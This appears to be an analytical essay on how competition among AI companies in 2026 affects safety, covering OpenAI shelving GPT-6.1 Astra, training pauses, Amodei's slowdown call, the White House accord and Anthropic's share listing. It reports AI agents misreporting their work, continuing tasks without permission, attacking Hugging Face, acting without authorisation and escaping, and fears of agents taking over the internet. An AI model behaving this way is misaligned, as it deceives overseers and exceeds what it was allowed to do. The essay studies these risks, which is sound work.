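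On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the internet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission.

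OpenAI has since turned some of these decisions into rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI writes that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". They include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it is too early to know how strict they will be.

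OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI's decision to pause the training run in August is better evidence, because customers would not have noticed if the run had gone ahead.

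### Did rivals decide how long the pauses lasted?

OpenAI's published conditions for ending the September pause were technical and did not mention competitors. But three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research, both outside evaluators, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, Jaspreet Singh reports in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. With a longer pause, OpenAI might have caught these problems before restarting. This does not prove that OpenAI hurried because of its rivals, since a company with no competitors could also have missed them.

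The gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra lasted about seven weeks, until OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 about a week earlier. The timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, because AI companies release models so often that launches commonly fall close together by chance. If a rival launches a major model every 60 days, a launch on a randomly chosen date has about a 27% chance (16/60) of falling within eight days of one of the rival's launches.

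Internal records would be better evidence than launch dates. If OpenAI's safety staff had asked for a longer pause and its leaders had refused because of competition from Anthropic, the case would meet all three requirements. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to overrule such advice, but outsiders rarely learn when they do.

When OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic had a chance to slow down too. thezvi proposed that Anthropic hold back new top models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic had a clear lead, so it had relatively little to lose by waiting. It released Fable 5.2 six weeks later, before OpenAI had released its next Astra model. OpenAI's delay evidently did not lead Anthropic to delay as well, though Anthropic may simply have judged that Fable 5.2 was safe.

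### The call for a common slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress throughout the AI industry. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, according to Akshita Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). He wanted companies to take more time to make each model safe, but did not propose that they stop training.

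Amodei gave two main reasons for the AI industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had chosen targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the danger, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

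His plan has three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including desks and company laptops.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards, if necessary with exemptions from competition law.
- Governments seek a worldwide arrangement that includes China, possibly with a "speed limit" on how fast AI can improve itself.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic, agreed with Amodei but made no such promise in the posts the newspaper quotes.

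The steps that would directly slow AI development require others to agree. Amodei also thinks American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). He therefore wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

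His reluctance to slow down alone is consistent with Gan's race model. In the model, if one of three companies cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, its rivals slow only slightly, to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three cut to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 52%. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before the essay appeared, wrote that many safety researchers "feel their companies are trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

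Outside evaluators could make it easier for AI companies to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can restrain each other only if they find out quickly when a rival speeds up. Amodei's evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, but the company could remove commercially sensitive details. Those might include details rivals would need to check whether Anthropic had slowed down.

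Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that jointly agree to hold back products may break it, even if their purpose is safety. This is why thezvi suggested that Anthropic should delay its models without announcing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027. It would probably face fewer legal problems if it set safety requirements and let each company choose its own release dates.

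Not everyone wants a slowdown. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", and President Trump called such worries a "hoax", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Both Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have a financial interest in the question. Faster development sells more of Nvidia's chips, while a slowdown that preserved the current ranking of AI companies would benefit a company in the lead.

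### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of checks:

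- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the signatories' terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They also set no penalties and no limit on the pace of development.

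Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each company can still choose how much computing power to devote to more capable AI, and gains as much as before from getting ahead. Turning the four layers into law, which the signatories say may make sense over time, would not change this.

Audits could still make AI safer. Suppose audits make safety research 25% more productive in Gan's model. If the companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they race faster, it falls only to 66%. If safety research becomes 50% more productive, the chance falls to 59%, instead of the 51% it would reach at the old speed. Faster racing therefore cancels a quarter to a third of the benefit.

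The signatories argue that the checks are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and will give customers and the public more confidence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a "significant positive step" because the leader of every major American AI developer had accepted several layers of review, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An outside check is an improvement for any company that previously judged only its own work.

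Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that audits affect safety but not speed. OpenAI's experience suggests that safety and speed are harder to separate, since its own safety reviews have slowed its releases. An audit works like a pause if it finds a serious flaw and the company stops training until engineers fix it.

Under the accord, however, companies promise to fix problems but set no deadline, and they can keep training in the meantime. Each company also chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. A company under pressure to release a model could pick a lenient auditor, and its rivals would have no way to tell. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek did not sign.

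### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could add to the commercial pressure on the company. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts that the company may not want to miss. In other industries, injuries were more common at companies that barely met such forecasts. Employees who own shares also have more to lose if delaying a model makes the share price fall.

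But a listing also brings in money without another private funding round, which could make a delay easier to afford. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so Anthropic now has an extra legal reason to be accurate about the dangers of its models.

Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law therefore lets them give up profit for safety, but rarely requires it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not members of the public who fear an AI catastrophe.

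The same directors approve changes to Anthropic's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to protect its public mission. These arrangements were already in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, months before the listing, so they did not prevent competition from weakening a commitment even while the company was private.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

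The organisers also cite the February decision to drop the promise to pause. Forecasters should not count that decision twice, once on its own and once through the signatures. The signatures are evidence of how many experts distrust Anthropic, but few of the signatories are likely to have seen its internal safety work.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

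Some employees of AI companies have discussed keeping future top models for internal use only. This would not necessarily slow the race, because the companies could still use the models to develop better ones. Anthropic points out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Shareholders will probably push for release, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers.

Nobody can yet tell whether the listing has changed Anthropic's behaviour. One warning sign would be if the company repeatedly shortened its tests near the end of a quarter, especially when revenue was slightly below analysts' forecasts.

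### Does competition make AI safer?

Competition could also improve safety. Customers may leave a developer whose models lie or delete files, and companies may copy good safety practices so that they don't look reckless. Anthropic calls this copying a "race to the top".

Customers' preferences probably helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, since few people want an AI agent that misreports its own work. But customers also want agents that keep trying when they meet an obstacle. Such agents are more useful, but also more likely to get around restrictions. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and "avoiding laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

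Customers have even less influence over what happens before a release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so no customer could have refused to buy them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The most serious catastrophes might also begin inside an AI company, with a system that nobody outside it has used.

The evidence that companies copy each other is stronger. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. In September 2026, Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators within a day. Anthropic began to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα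 μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). But OpenAI may have been responding to the escape of its own agents rather than copying Anthropic.

Companies seem to copy safety measures more readily when the burden is small. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company that did it alone. Anthropic has promised to match a rival's better safeguards only if they cost about the same or less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from a 2025 safety index by the Future of Life Institute. No company scored above D for its preparations against existential risk, almost two years after Anthropic's first policy. The institute may grade harshly, given its campaign against superintelligence, and the index predates OpenAI's new rules.

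Copying safety policies from one company to another has worked best where governments turned the policies into law. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and company policies such as Anthropic's helped shape those rules. A legal requirement also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because rivals in the same market have to comply too.

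The best evidence for a race to the top is OpenAI's pause in August. OpenAI paused partly because Astra might cross a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, a type of policy that Anthropic introduced first. Its other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which might have led it to pause even without a written policy. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause six months before OpenAI paused.
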